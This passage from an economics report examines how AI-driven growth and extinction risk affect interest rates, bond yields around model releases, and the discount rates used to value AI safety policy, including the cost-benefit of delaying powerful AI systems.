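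Some economic models also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, they have no reason to save less when growth makes everyone richer. The same is true if AI keeps inventing goods so attractive that an extra dollar stays as useful as it is today. Chow and colleagues point out that expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

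### Saving for a bad outcome

A more serious difficulty is that uncertainty makes people save more. If growth varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation s, the formula in Chow and colleagues' paper becomes

r = ρ + h + ηg − ½η²s²

Suppose η is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 5 percent. The growth term then adds 6 points to the interest rate. Ordinary yearly fluctuations in growth would need a standard deviation of 17 percent to cancel this, which is hard to imagine. But if people are unsure about the average growth rate over the whole period, the deduction for uncertainty grows with the time horizon, as in Barrage and Nordhaus's model, and is 30 times as large for a 30-year bond. A standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in average growth would then cancel all 6 points. That much uncertainty implies roughly a 1 in 40 chance that consumption shrinks by more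 than 1 percent a year on average for thirty years, which is not a strange belief given how much experts disagree about AI.

Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result from company spending in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026). They estimate that technology companies' spending on data centres makes sense only if the companies expect growth of about 7 percent a year, with a great deal of risk. With an η of 1, an increase in growth from 2 to 7 percent would ordinarily add 5 percentage points to the real rate. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point because people save much more as a precaution, while the extra return on shares rises by about 3 points. The companies may be wrong about their prospects, and as Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out, the model covers AI's benefits but not its dangers.

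Those dangers can raise or lower interest rates. A 1 percent chance that humanity dies out next year raises the one-year interest rate by 1 percentage point. Suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance that an AI disaster halves everyone's consumption, but governments still repay their debts. With an η of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much in the disaster as it would otherwise be. The expected value of a safe dollar next year is 0.99 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 times what it would be without the risk, so the interest rate falls by about 3 points.

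Real interest rates would fall if people feared that AI would impoverish them, and rise if they feared it would kill them. An investor who feared both equally would accept a lower rate than one who feared neither. Fear of a permanent loss of human control could raise or lower rates, depending on what people expected to own afterwards.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

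Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks after the model's release. Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, which is plausible because outside testers often see a model early. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

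To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time for the 30-day windows.

They then used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases into good and bad news. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around the time of 17 releases and moved it back around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. Chance would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time for the shorter windows and 4 percent for the longer ones. Yields did not rise significantly around the disappointing releases, possibly because those releases weren't really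 bad news. On average, they still slightly raised the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040.

The result held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release or controlled for other economic news. But the 30 releases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because 16 of them came in 2025 and the 61-trading-day windows around them overlap so much that almost any news that year falls near a release. It is also puzzling that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use, moved much differently around releases than around random dates.

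### What falling yields could mean

In the simplest model, where everybody shares in the economy's gains and losses, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome that makes money useless, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, with an η of 2, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year to explain the fall in yields. If growth expectations stayed the same, it would instead have had to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

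Over all 30 releases, this adds up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly risk of catastrophe. Both are hard to believe. The first would wipe out most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. The second would require investors to have started with a yearly risk of at least 2.93 percent, or almost 60 percent over thirty years. That risk alone would account for more than the 30-year real yield, which was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

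The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds are also evidence against an explanation based only on extreme outcomes. Both kinds of bond would become worthless if money did, so a change in the chance of this should move their prices in the same proportion. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years and longer.

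Other economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI could lower yields even though investors expect faster growth. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the American government's large debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price.

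Caleb Maresca's explanation is that if AI's gains go to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds lose wages, the bondholders will expect to be poorer and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his main example, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less than this, because the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and would want to spend some of their future riches early. That argument fails if the winners from AI keep nearly all their wealth in shares, because everyone else then sets the price of safe bonds.

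Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income, and over time their saving pushes interest rates down. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect lower consumption.

Daniel Björkegren compared releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, with releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. This would fit an explanation based on wealth, because a closed model's profits go to a few owners, while an open model spreads the gains. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, and still found that yields fell around good news, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

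The wealth and saving explanations seem the most promising on present evidence, though nobody has tested them directly. Andrews and Farboodi have shown only that investors probably respond to AI news, which weakens the objection that investors never think about AI. The investors' response doesn't support the idea that fear of extinction is pushing interest rates up.

### The rise in real rates since 2020

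Real interest rates have nevertheless risen since 2020, and some commentators attribute the rise to AI. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that spending on AI and hopes of higher productivity were pushing up borrowing costs, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Such investment could raise rates even if savers expected no change in their own incomes, because companies have to borrow to build data centres. US Federal Reserve officials disagree with each other about AI's effect on rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks it will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

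Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested the main explanations for the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. They measured it as the average expected rate five to ten years ahead, using daily estimates from four models of bond prices. For each model's estimate, they added up the changes during the three days around each important piece of news, from the estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

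| Period counted | Average change in the natural rate | Range across the four estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around 52 pieces of news on taxes and spending | +0.23 points | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around 26 dates of AI model releases | −0.28 points | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points | −0.39 to −0.06 |

AI news therefore lowered the natural rate, so it doesn't explain the rate's rise. The shorter windows also partly address the worry about Andrews and Farboodi's overlapping windows, since much less unrelated news can arrive in three days. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, which is another reason to doubt the AI explanation.

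Christensen and Rudebusch admit that investors may learn about AI more gradually, from company results or from watching people use it, which their method would miss. They call the rise in real rates a puzzle because none of the three kinds of news explains most of it.

Even after this rise, real yields are far below the levels in Chow and colleagues' examples. Inflation-linked British government bonds yielded about 2 percent when Freeman and Groom reviewed the Treasury's discount rate in 2026. At most, we can conclude that investors do not consider explosive growth or extinction likely in the near future. A yield of 2 percent could include a small addition for extinction risk, a larger deduction for precautionary saving, or neither.

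### Discounting with a rate that AI risk has moved

Chow and colleagues predict that real interest rates will rise if investors come to fear extinction. A government that takes its discount rate for AI policy from the market would then give less weight to the future, and so less weight to preventing the extinction that investors fear.

If investors would discount at 3 percent without AI risk, a benefit of $1 billion a year that lasts as long as humanity does would be worth $33.3 billion. With a permanent extinction hazard of h per year, the same benefit would be worth $1/(0.03 + h) billion. Removing the hazard is worth the difference between the two.

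Suppose an analyst uses the market rate, which has risen to 3 percent plus h, to discount the benefits of a policy that removes the hazard. An analyst who also multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that humanity would otherwise have died out by then counts the hazard twice, because the market rate already includes h.

| Extinction hazard from AI | Market rate | True value of removing it | Analyst's figure |
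|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 4% | $8.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 3% a year | 6% | $16.7 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 10% a year | 13% | $25.6 billion | $3.3 billion |

The true value of removing the danger rises with the danger. The analyst's figure hardly changes at first and then falls, so prevention looks less worthwhile at a hazard of 10 percent a year than at 1 percent. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner note that higher discount rates reduce the weight given to AI's benefits as well as to the later risk of extinction. But benefits that arrive within a few years lose much less value than the centuries that a catastrophe would destroy.

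If investors see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the ten-year real rate rises by about 1.1 points. An analyst who also applies this higher rate to later centuries will discount them far too heavily, because the danger is a one-off. Britain's fixed catastrophe allowance can lead to the same mistake.

If interest rates rise because investors expect rapid growth, a high discount rate is reasonable for money. Applying that rate to lives is misleading unless the analyst also raises the value of a life as people grow richer. An analyst who kept today's value and discounted at 31 percent a year would treat a death in ten years as about one-fifteenth as bad as a death now.

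The error can also go the other way. If people save more because they fear an AI disaster that would leave them alive but poor, market rates fall, which gives distant benefits more weight. A policy that removed the danger would also remove the reason for the low rate, so an analyst who kept using that rate would overstate the value of later benefits.

Nobody knows how much AI has affected the market rate, or even whether it has raised or lowered it. An analyst therefore can't reliably subtract that effect and account for the danger separately, by estimating the chance of survival with and without each policy. It is safer to use rates from before investors had much reason to think about AI. The 2 percent rate that the White House set in 2023 came from a thirty-year average that ended in 2022, so AI can hardly have affected it. But the same guidance tied later rates to a moving average of bond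 yields. If it had stayed in force, any change in investors' fears about AI would gradually have affected the rate that officials used to judge AI policy.

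## Whether a market rate can be applied to human extinction

A market rate comes from people giving up a little consumption now for a little more later, even if the rate dates from before investors had much reason to think about AI. Extinction removes the people as well as the consumption, so applying a market rate to it requires some argument.

### Small changes and total loss

Cost-benefit analysis usually multiplies each year's gain by u′(c), the welfare that one more unit of consumption adds. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examine the error in this method when a project is large enough to change how well off people are. If η is 1 and a project adds 10 percent to one year's consumption, the method overstates the gain in welfare by about 5 percent, because the last units add less welfare than the first.

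The method errs in the other direction for losses, and the error grows quickly. The table shows the welfare lost when consumption falls for a year. The unit is a year's consumption, with every dollar valued the same as the first dollar lost.

| Fall in consumption | Usual method | True loss if η is 1 | True loss if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
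| 90% | 0.90 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 |

Dietz and Hepburn used Nordhaus's DICE model to value a global programme to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 0.5, the usual method undervalued the programme by $25 trillion, or roughly 30 percent. With an η of 1, the programme raised welfare slightly, but the usual method showed a loss on two of the three growth paths an analyst might use to set the discount rate. They warn against relying on a result so close to zero.

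Defenders of market rates can reasonably reply that an analyst could use market data to choose ρ and η and then, as Nordhaus and Stern both did, compare total welfare with and without the policy. Also, a programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 5 to 4.9 percent makes a small change, even though extinction itself would be a large one. Expected welfare falls in proportion to the risk, so each tenth of a percentage point is worth the same.

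The analyst still has to value what extinction would destroy, and interest rates contain no information about that. They depend on u′(c), the value of a little more consumption, and not on u(c), the value of being alive to consume it. Adding the same constant to the welfare of every year of life leaves u′(c) and all interest rates unchanged. Two societies could therefore have identical interest rates even if a year of life is worth one year's consumption in the first and six years' consumption in the second. An analyst would have to look at what people pay for safety to tell the two apart.

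### The value of life in a richer world

Suppose that an analyst has worked out what a year of life is worth today and wants to discount a year of life a century from now. Let u(c) be the welfare of a year at consumption c, compared with not being alive. To avoid a small chance q of losing the year, a person will pay up to x, where x × u′(c) = q × u(c). The money value of the year, v, is x divided by q:

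v = u(c) / u′(c)

When consumption rises by 1 percent, u′(c) falls by η percent and u(c) rises by c/v percent. If consumption grows at a rate g, v therefore grows at ηg + (c/v)g. Discounting v at the Ramsey rate leaves

(ρ + ηg) − (ηg + (c/v)g) = ρ − (c/v)g

The ηg terms cancel. The last term reflects how life gets better as people grow richer. If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption and growth is 2 percent, this term is a third of a percentage point. When η is greater than 1, v grows faster than consumption, so the term shrinks towards zero and the net rate approaches ρ.

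Putting numbers on this requires a formula for u(c). *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) uses one that reduces to u(c) = 1/D − 1/c when η is 2, where D is a level of consumption so low that people die. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones had used nearly the same formula and argued that it fits the evidence on health spending and the value of a statistical life.

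The table assumes that yearly consumption is $40,000 today and that a year of life is worth six times that. It also assumes a ρ of 1 percent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which together give a discount rate for goods of 5 percent.

| Delay | Value of a year of life at the time | Present value at 5% | Present value at 5% if the analyst keeps today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
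| 50 years | $2.0 million | $161,000 | $19,700 |
| 100 years | $15 million | $101,000 | $1,600 |
| 200 years | $830 million | $37,800 | $11 |

The third column falls by slightly less than 1 percent a year, and the last by the full 5 percent.

The derivation assumes that growth continues and that a single η describes both how fast money loses value as people get richer and how people trade money for safety. The second assumption implies that people in 2226 would give up almost 4 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a year of life, while people today would give up 0.06 percent. If the value of life rose only in proportion to consumption, a year of life a century from now would have a present value of about $11,900 at a 5 percent discount rate. But that slower rise implies an η of about 0.83 instead of 2, which would lower the discount rate for goods from 5 percent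 to 2.7 percent. The net rate would again be slightly below ρ. An analyst gets a much higher net rate only by using one η for money and another for lives.

The British Treasury's guidance of February 2026 left the wealth term out of the discount rate for life and health, so a year of life a century away counted for 28 percent as much as one today. At the American rates of 3 and 7 percent, that year counts for 5 percent and 0.1 percent, unless the agency raises the value of life as incomes grow. It is reasonable either to leave out the wealth term or to raise the value of life, but doing both would count growth twice.

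A defender of market rates can answer that money for saving lives could also be invested. At 5 percent, a fund grows 148-fold in a century, so a hospital that waited could save 148 times as many people if saving a life cost no more by then. This argument is sound when a danger leaves other people to save later, but it fails for extinction, as the compensation fund does, because no one would be left to save.

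### Payments that nobody collects

A financial asset is worth something only if somebody is there to receive the payments. In the standard theory, which Andrews and Farboodi set out, investors weight each possible payment by a stochastic discount factor, M, which measures how much a unit of consumption is worth to them in the circumstances where it arrives. M is normally above zero in every possible future. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it would be zero after human extinction, because investors place no value on payments that no human will receive. If s is the chance that humanity survives until the payment date, then

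price = s × (expected value of M × payment, given survival)

A bond's price therefore depends on the probability of extinction but not on how bad extinction would be. Suppose one investor would give up everything to prevent extinction and another doesn't care what happens after their own death. If they agree about s and about the futures in which people survive, they will pay the same for a bond. The price of fire insurance, by contrast, reflects how much people want money after a fire, because the owner of a burnt house can still claim. No contract can pay anyone after extinction, so people can't express their concern about it by buying one.

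Defenders of market rates can partly answer this objection by comparing risky and safe assets that pay on the same date. Since s lowers the prices of all such assets by the same proportion, the comparison still shows how people feel about being rich or poor, provided that they survive. The level of a market rate is harder to interpret because it includes a hazard of unknown size. If flat buyers in Britain shared Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and expected any such catastrophe to mean extinction, the hazard would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.6 percent rate on distant rents.

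Counting the risk of extinction twice, in the discount rate and in the forecast of survival, causes a larger error the longer the higher rate applies. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now, and a policy would remove that danger. The risk adds about 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year rate. Without any allowance for extinction, the analyst would discount welfare at 1 percent.

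| Treatment of the extra 1.05 points | Value of the policy, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|
| Left out of the rate | 9.0 |
| Added for the first ten years | 8.1 |
| Added for every year | 4.0 |

The second row understates the policy's value by a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself. The third row understates it by more than half. As with the British catastrophe allowance, the hazard should be counted only in the forecast.

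### Prevention as insurance

People buy house insurance, even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, because the money comes when they need it most. Protection against a disaster has the same attraction, so its discount rate should arguably be lower than the rate on a safe bond. Giglio and colleagues used house prices to estimate an upper limit on that rate in their 2021 paper on climate change.

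Giglio and colleagues first showed that housing is bad insurance. In the countries with data, real house prices fell by about 30 percent during the First World War and by 20 percent between 1939 and 1943. Housing is also exposed to climate change. They measured how often property listings in four American coastal states mentioned things like hurricanes and flood zones. When the share of such listings doubled, homes likely to flood if the sea rises lost 2 to 3 percent of their value relative to similar homes nearby. Their rents did not fall, so buyers seem to have been reacting to future danger rather than to worse living conditions.

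Investors require a higher return on a risky asset such as housing than on a safe bond, and a higher return on a safe bond than on insurance. If climate protection is treated as insurance, the return on long inflation-linked bonds is a ceiling on its discount rate, and where such bonds exist that ceiling is 1 to 2 percent. No such bonds cover payments a century away, so Giglio and colleagues used housing instead and concluded that the rate must be below the 2.6 percent on distant rents. At that rate, preventing $100 billion of damage in a hundred years is worth at least $7.7 billion, compared with $2.0 billion at the 4 percent that Nordhaus had used. The 2.6 percent ceiling is only as reliable as the housing estimate, which is in dispute. The later study of lease extensions would put the ceiling at about 3.4 percent for 2024.

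In their model, a disaster cuts consumption by 21 percent, and the economy then partly recovers. Protection is therefore most valuable just after the disaster, and its discount rate rises with the time horizon, whereas rates fall in Weitzman's argument and the British schedule. The model also covers only investments too small to affect total consumption, so it does not avoid the problem that Dietz and Hepburn raise.

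The ranking reverses if climate change works like a tax. In Nordhaus's model, the damage is a share of output, so it is greatest when the economy has done well. Cutting emissions then brings most of its benefits in rich futures, so those benefits should be discounted at a rate above the safe one. Money and Banking's *Climate Finance* calls the choice between the two views critical and difficult, and notes that the rate could be negative if protection works as insurance.

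The right discount rate for AI safety work depends on the kind of catastrophe it would prevent. If AI disrupted power and payment systems and halved people's incomes, prevention would benefit them when they were poor, so its discount rate should be low. But AI able to kill everyone would probably come from the same progress that was making people rich. In many of the futures where safety work matters most, people would be well off, and an extra dollar would do them little good.

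The table compares three such futures, again with an η of 2 and a year of life worth six times yearly consumption today.

| Consumption in that future | Worth today of $1,000 of goods saved there | Worth today of a year of life saved there, in years of present consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | $4,000 | 5.0 |
| Same as today's | $1,000 | 6.0 |
| Ten times today's | $10 | 6.9 |

These figures leave out pure time preference. Whether the benefits of safety work come in rich or poor futures changes the value of the goods it saves by a factor of 400, but it changes the value of the lives saved by less than 40 percent. People in the rich future need money less but have better lives to lose, and these effects nearly cancel, just as the ηg terms did. So for extinction, the insurance argument doesn't justify a large change in the rate in either direction.

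The difference between total output and what people own matters much more if humans permanently lose control but survive than if they go extinct. Survivors might own very little of an economy with enormous output. An analyst who judged how well off they were by total output would treat prevention as a gain for the rich and discount it heavily, when it would in fact protect people from poverty.

### The dismal theorem

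Insurance is worth more when nobody knows how bad the disaster could be, and under the conditions of Weitzman's dismal theorem its value is unlimited. The present value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption depends on the expected value of marginal utility, u′(c). If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with a known standard deviation s, that expected value is finite, and uncertainty only lowers the interest rate by ½η²s².

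In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this gives the curve fat tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than it would under a bell curve. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a collapse in consumption shrinks only as a power of the collapse's size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. For large enough collapses, the growth in value outweighs the fall in probability, however many observations people have, so its expected value is infinite whatever the choice of ρ.

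Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a floor under consumption at D, the level at which people die. He set D using the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, which Weitzman thought might be closer for civilisation as a whole, the floor is 0.1 percent. With an η of 2, a unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the first floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the second. A 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to the floor therefore adds 1 to the value of a guaranteed unit in the first case and 100 in the second, so the result depends mostly on D, which nobody knows even roughly.

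Climate change was Weitzman's main example. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, but argued that having only rough estimates of the worst outcomes is a reason to worry about them more.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that fat tails alone do not make the theorem hold. Suppose the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is then finite as long as η is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when η is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when η is 3.5 and k is 1, although both tails are fat. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail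 was not fat enough for the theorem to hold.

He also objected that the theorem requires the loss of welfare to be unlimited as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which is absurd. The theorem also contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their severity would be irrelevant to what a government should do. In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details.

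Nordhaus seems right about the infinity. The theorem also fits extinction badly because Weitzman keeps the value of an extra unit of consumption at its maximum when consumption falls below the floor. Goods therefore count most in futures where everyone has died, though by Andrews and Farboodi's reasoning they should count for nothing there. The theorem is better suited to catastrophes that leave survivors starving, since a little more food would be worth almost anything to them. The loss from extinction is everyone's future welfare, which is finite if the worth of the future is finite.

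The case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the theorem, because the 5 or 10 percent risk in the survey of AI researchers is not a remote tail event. But Weitzman's more modest point, that the value placed on survival can matter more than the choice of interest rate, still applies.

### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government facing several possible catastrophes cannot decide whether to avert each one in isolation, even if it values each correctly.

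In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. Society can prevent either by giving up a share of its consumption both now and at that date. With an η of 2 and no discounting, it would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to prevent one of them, and up to 60 percent, rather than 80, to prevent both. Suppose preventing each one costs 35 percent. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society does best to carry out only one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so giving up another 35 percent of what is left hurts more.

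Society would pay 40 percent to prevent one of the catastrophes when the other also threatens, but 33 percent if it were the only threat. The other danger raises the figure because it may leave people poor, and a further loss would then hurt them more. But it lowers the amount society would pay to prevent extinction, because someone who expects to be poorer has slightly less to lose by dying.

In the general model, catastrophes arrive at random and permanently lower consumption. Let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share that prevention actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into welfare terms:

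B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of projects maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, where B is a project's benefit and K is its cost. Because benefits add while costs multiply, each project makes the next harder to justify. Once society has decided to prevent a first catastrophe, it should prevent a second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also give the wrong answer. In one example with three catastrophes, preventing the worst is the best single project, but preventing only the other two is better.

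Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, none of them AI, using rough figures that they describe as speculative. Each project passes the test on its own.

| Catastrophe | Most society would pay (η = 2) | Cost of prevention | Prevent if η is 2? | Prevent if η is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 15.9% | 2% | yes | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 3% | yes | yes |
| Floods | 6.1% | 2% | yes | yes |
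| Storms | 5.1% | 2% | yes | no |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 4% | no | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 3% | yes | no |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1% | no | no |

The climate result reverses because a climate catastrophe is rare but very damaging, and a higher η gives more weight to large losses. Some catastrophes kill people rather than make them poorer. Martin and Pindyck value a life at six times lifetime consumption, so they treat a given chance of death as at least five times as bad as losing the same percentage of consumption. Their model counts deaths as a fall in the income of the survivors, but extinction would end consumption altogether.

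Whether the rule matters for AI depends on how much governments spend on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's budget is far too small to affect what America can afford elsewhere. In Jones's baseline, however, people spend 15.8 percent of their income on AI safety. With an η of 2, each remaining dollar is worth about 40 percent more to them, so a pandemic or climate programme would need benefits about 40 percent larger to justify its cost. A government that spent on that scale would have to set its budgets for AI, pandemics and climate together.

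## How far the choice of rate changes a decision about AI

Suppose a government can delay the release of a powerful AI system by one year. People then go without the system's benefits for that year, which costs them a share c of a year's world welfare. Safety researchers use the time to lower the chance that AI causes extinction by Δ. If everything after today is worth W years of present welfare, the lower risk is worth Δ × W years, so the delay pays when

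Δ > c / W

The discount rate matters mainly through W, because most of the cost comes early.

### One year's delay under each position

The table sets c at 10 percent and assumes that yearly welfare stays constant for as long as humanity survives. Its figures were calculated for this report rather than taken from a published source. With a constant rate or hazard of h a year, W equals 1/h.

| How the future counts | W, in years of present welfare | Smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies the delay |
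|---|---|---|
| 7 percent rate on welfare | 14 | 0.7 points |
| Only the 40 years that people now alive have left | 40 | 0.25 points |
| 2 percent rate on welfare | 50 | 0.2 points |
| Housing rate less rent growth (1.9 percent) | 53 | 0.19 points |
| Britain's falling rates for health (February 2026) | 79 | 0.13 points |
| Economists' median ρ (0.5 percent) | 200 | 0.05 points |
| Extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, as Stern assumed | 1,000 | 0.01 points |
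| Extinction hazard of 0.01 percent | 10,000 | 0.001 points |

The housing row subtracts rent growth on the assumption that the money value of a year of life grows as fast as rents. The British row extends the Treasury's last official rate forever, although the Treasury's own schedule stops at 125 years.

Discounting at market rates gives the future about as much weight as counting only the lifetimes of people alive today, but it distributes that weight differently. At 2 percent, a year of life in 2100 has a little under a quarter of the weight of a year today, whoever lives it. Counting only present lives gives full weight to a year lived in 2100 by someone who is a child today, and none to a year lived by anyone born later. The two approaches would still lead to the same decision about almost any delay.

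The dispute over the housing evidence matters less here than it does for a benefit in 2226. The lease extensions implied a yield of 2.7 percent in 2024, which makes W 37 years and the break-even cut 0.27 points. The 5.2 percent yield of the early 2000s gives 19 years and 0.52 points. Discounting welfare only by Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent gives 67 years and 0.15 points.

Leaving aside the 7 percent rate, the choice of rate therefore changes the decision only if a year's delay cuts the risk by between 0.001 and 0.25 percentage points. If AI poses a 5 percent risk of extinction, 0.25 points is a twentieth of that risk. An older guess, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), was that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) lowers the risk by about 1 point, starting from 50 percent. That is four times the reduction that people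 who count only present lives would require, but the essay treats a tenfold error as acceptable. If the true figure is 0.1 points, the delay is not justified for those people or at a 2 percent rate, but it is easily justified at the economists' median ρ.

### What a year of AI is worth

A c of 10 percent means that AI would make everyone's life 10 percent better from the day of its release. Greater wealth may not improve life by that much. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, points out that if a year of life is now worth six years' consumption, its value on the same scale can never exceed 7 when η is 2, or 6.5 when η is 3. Unlimited consumption would thus improve life by at most 17 percent when η is 2 and 8 percent when η is 3. If η is 1, there is no ceiling, and a tenfold rise in consumption would improve life by 38 percent.

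With a c of 38 percent, people who count only present lives would need a cut of almost 1 point, or somewhat less if they consider that a better future is more worth saving. Growiec and Prettner also found that the curvature of welfare strongly affects how much risk society tolerates. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, faster growth raises the extinction hazard up to some limit. Society then tolerates very little risk when η is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When η is 1 or less, it tolerates much more, and the amount depends on growth.

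Health gains can raise c much further. Suppose 1 percent of people die during the year of delay, and AI would have given half of them another 20 years of life. The delay then reduces welfare by an extra tenth of a year's worth (0.01 × 0.5 × 20), which doubles c to 20 percent and doubles every threshold in the table.

With Bostrom's figures of a 2.5 percent annual death rate and 1,400-year lives after a successful launch, a year's delay loses roughly 34 years of present welfare. These figures also lengthen the lives at stake. If the launch risk is small, people who count only present lives would accept the delay only if it cut that risk by about 2.4 percentage points, ten times the threshold in the table. With a launch risk of 10 percent, the threshold is 2.2 points without discounting and 1.9 points at a 3 percent rate. The difference is small because discounting shrinks both the loss from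 delay and the value of survival. For anyone who expects gains on this scale, the likelihood of those gains matters more than the discount rate.

Someone who expects humanity to last 10,000 years would also need a larger reduction in risk to justify a delay. If the people saved add to the population rather than replace later births, the delay must cut the risk by 0.34 percentage points to make up for 34 lost years of welfare, compared with 0.001 in the table.

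The forum post describes a case in which the rate does settle the decision. AI brings growth of 30 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and a six-month pause would lower that chance to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, but in the unfavourable cases it can lower it by around 0.4 percent. The post also calculated the best length of pause, but a correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code for this calculation, so those results are less useful.

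### A model of pacing

Delay looks much better if safety research is productive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that slower progress could give this research an extra year or two. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what an AI company could do with that time.

The company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger AI and researching safety. It starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

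Two kinds of danger make up the monthly hazard. One comes from operating the current model (h), and the other from each step to a stronger one (k times the speed of progress, v). Safety knowledge S reduces both:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. At that productivity, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year removes almost two-thirds. This estimate is far more optimistic than the 2022 guess of 1 point a year.

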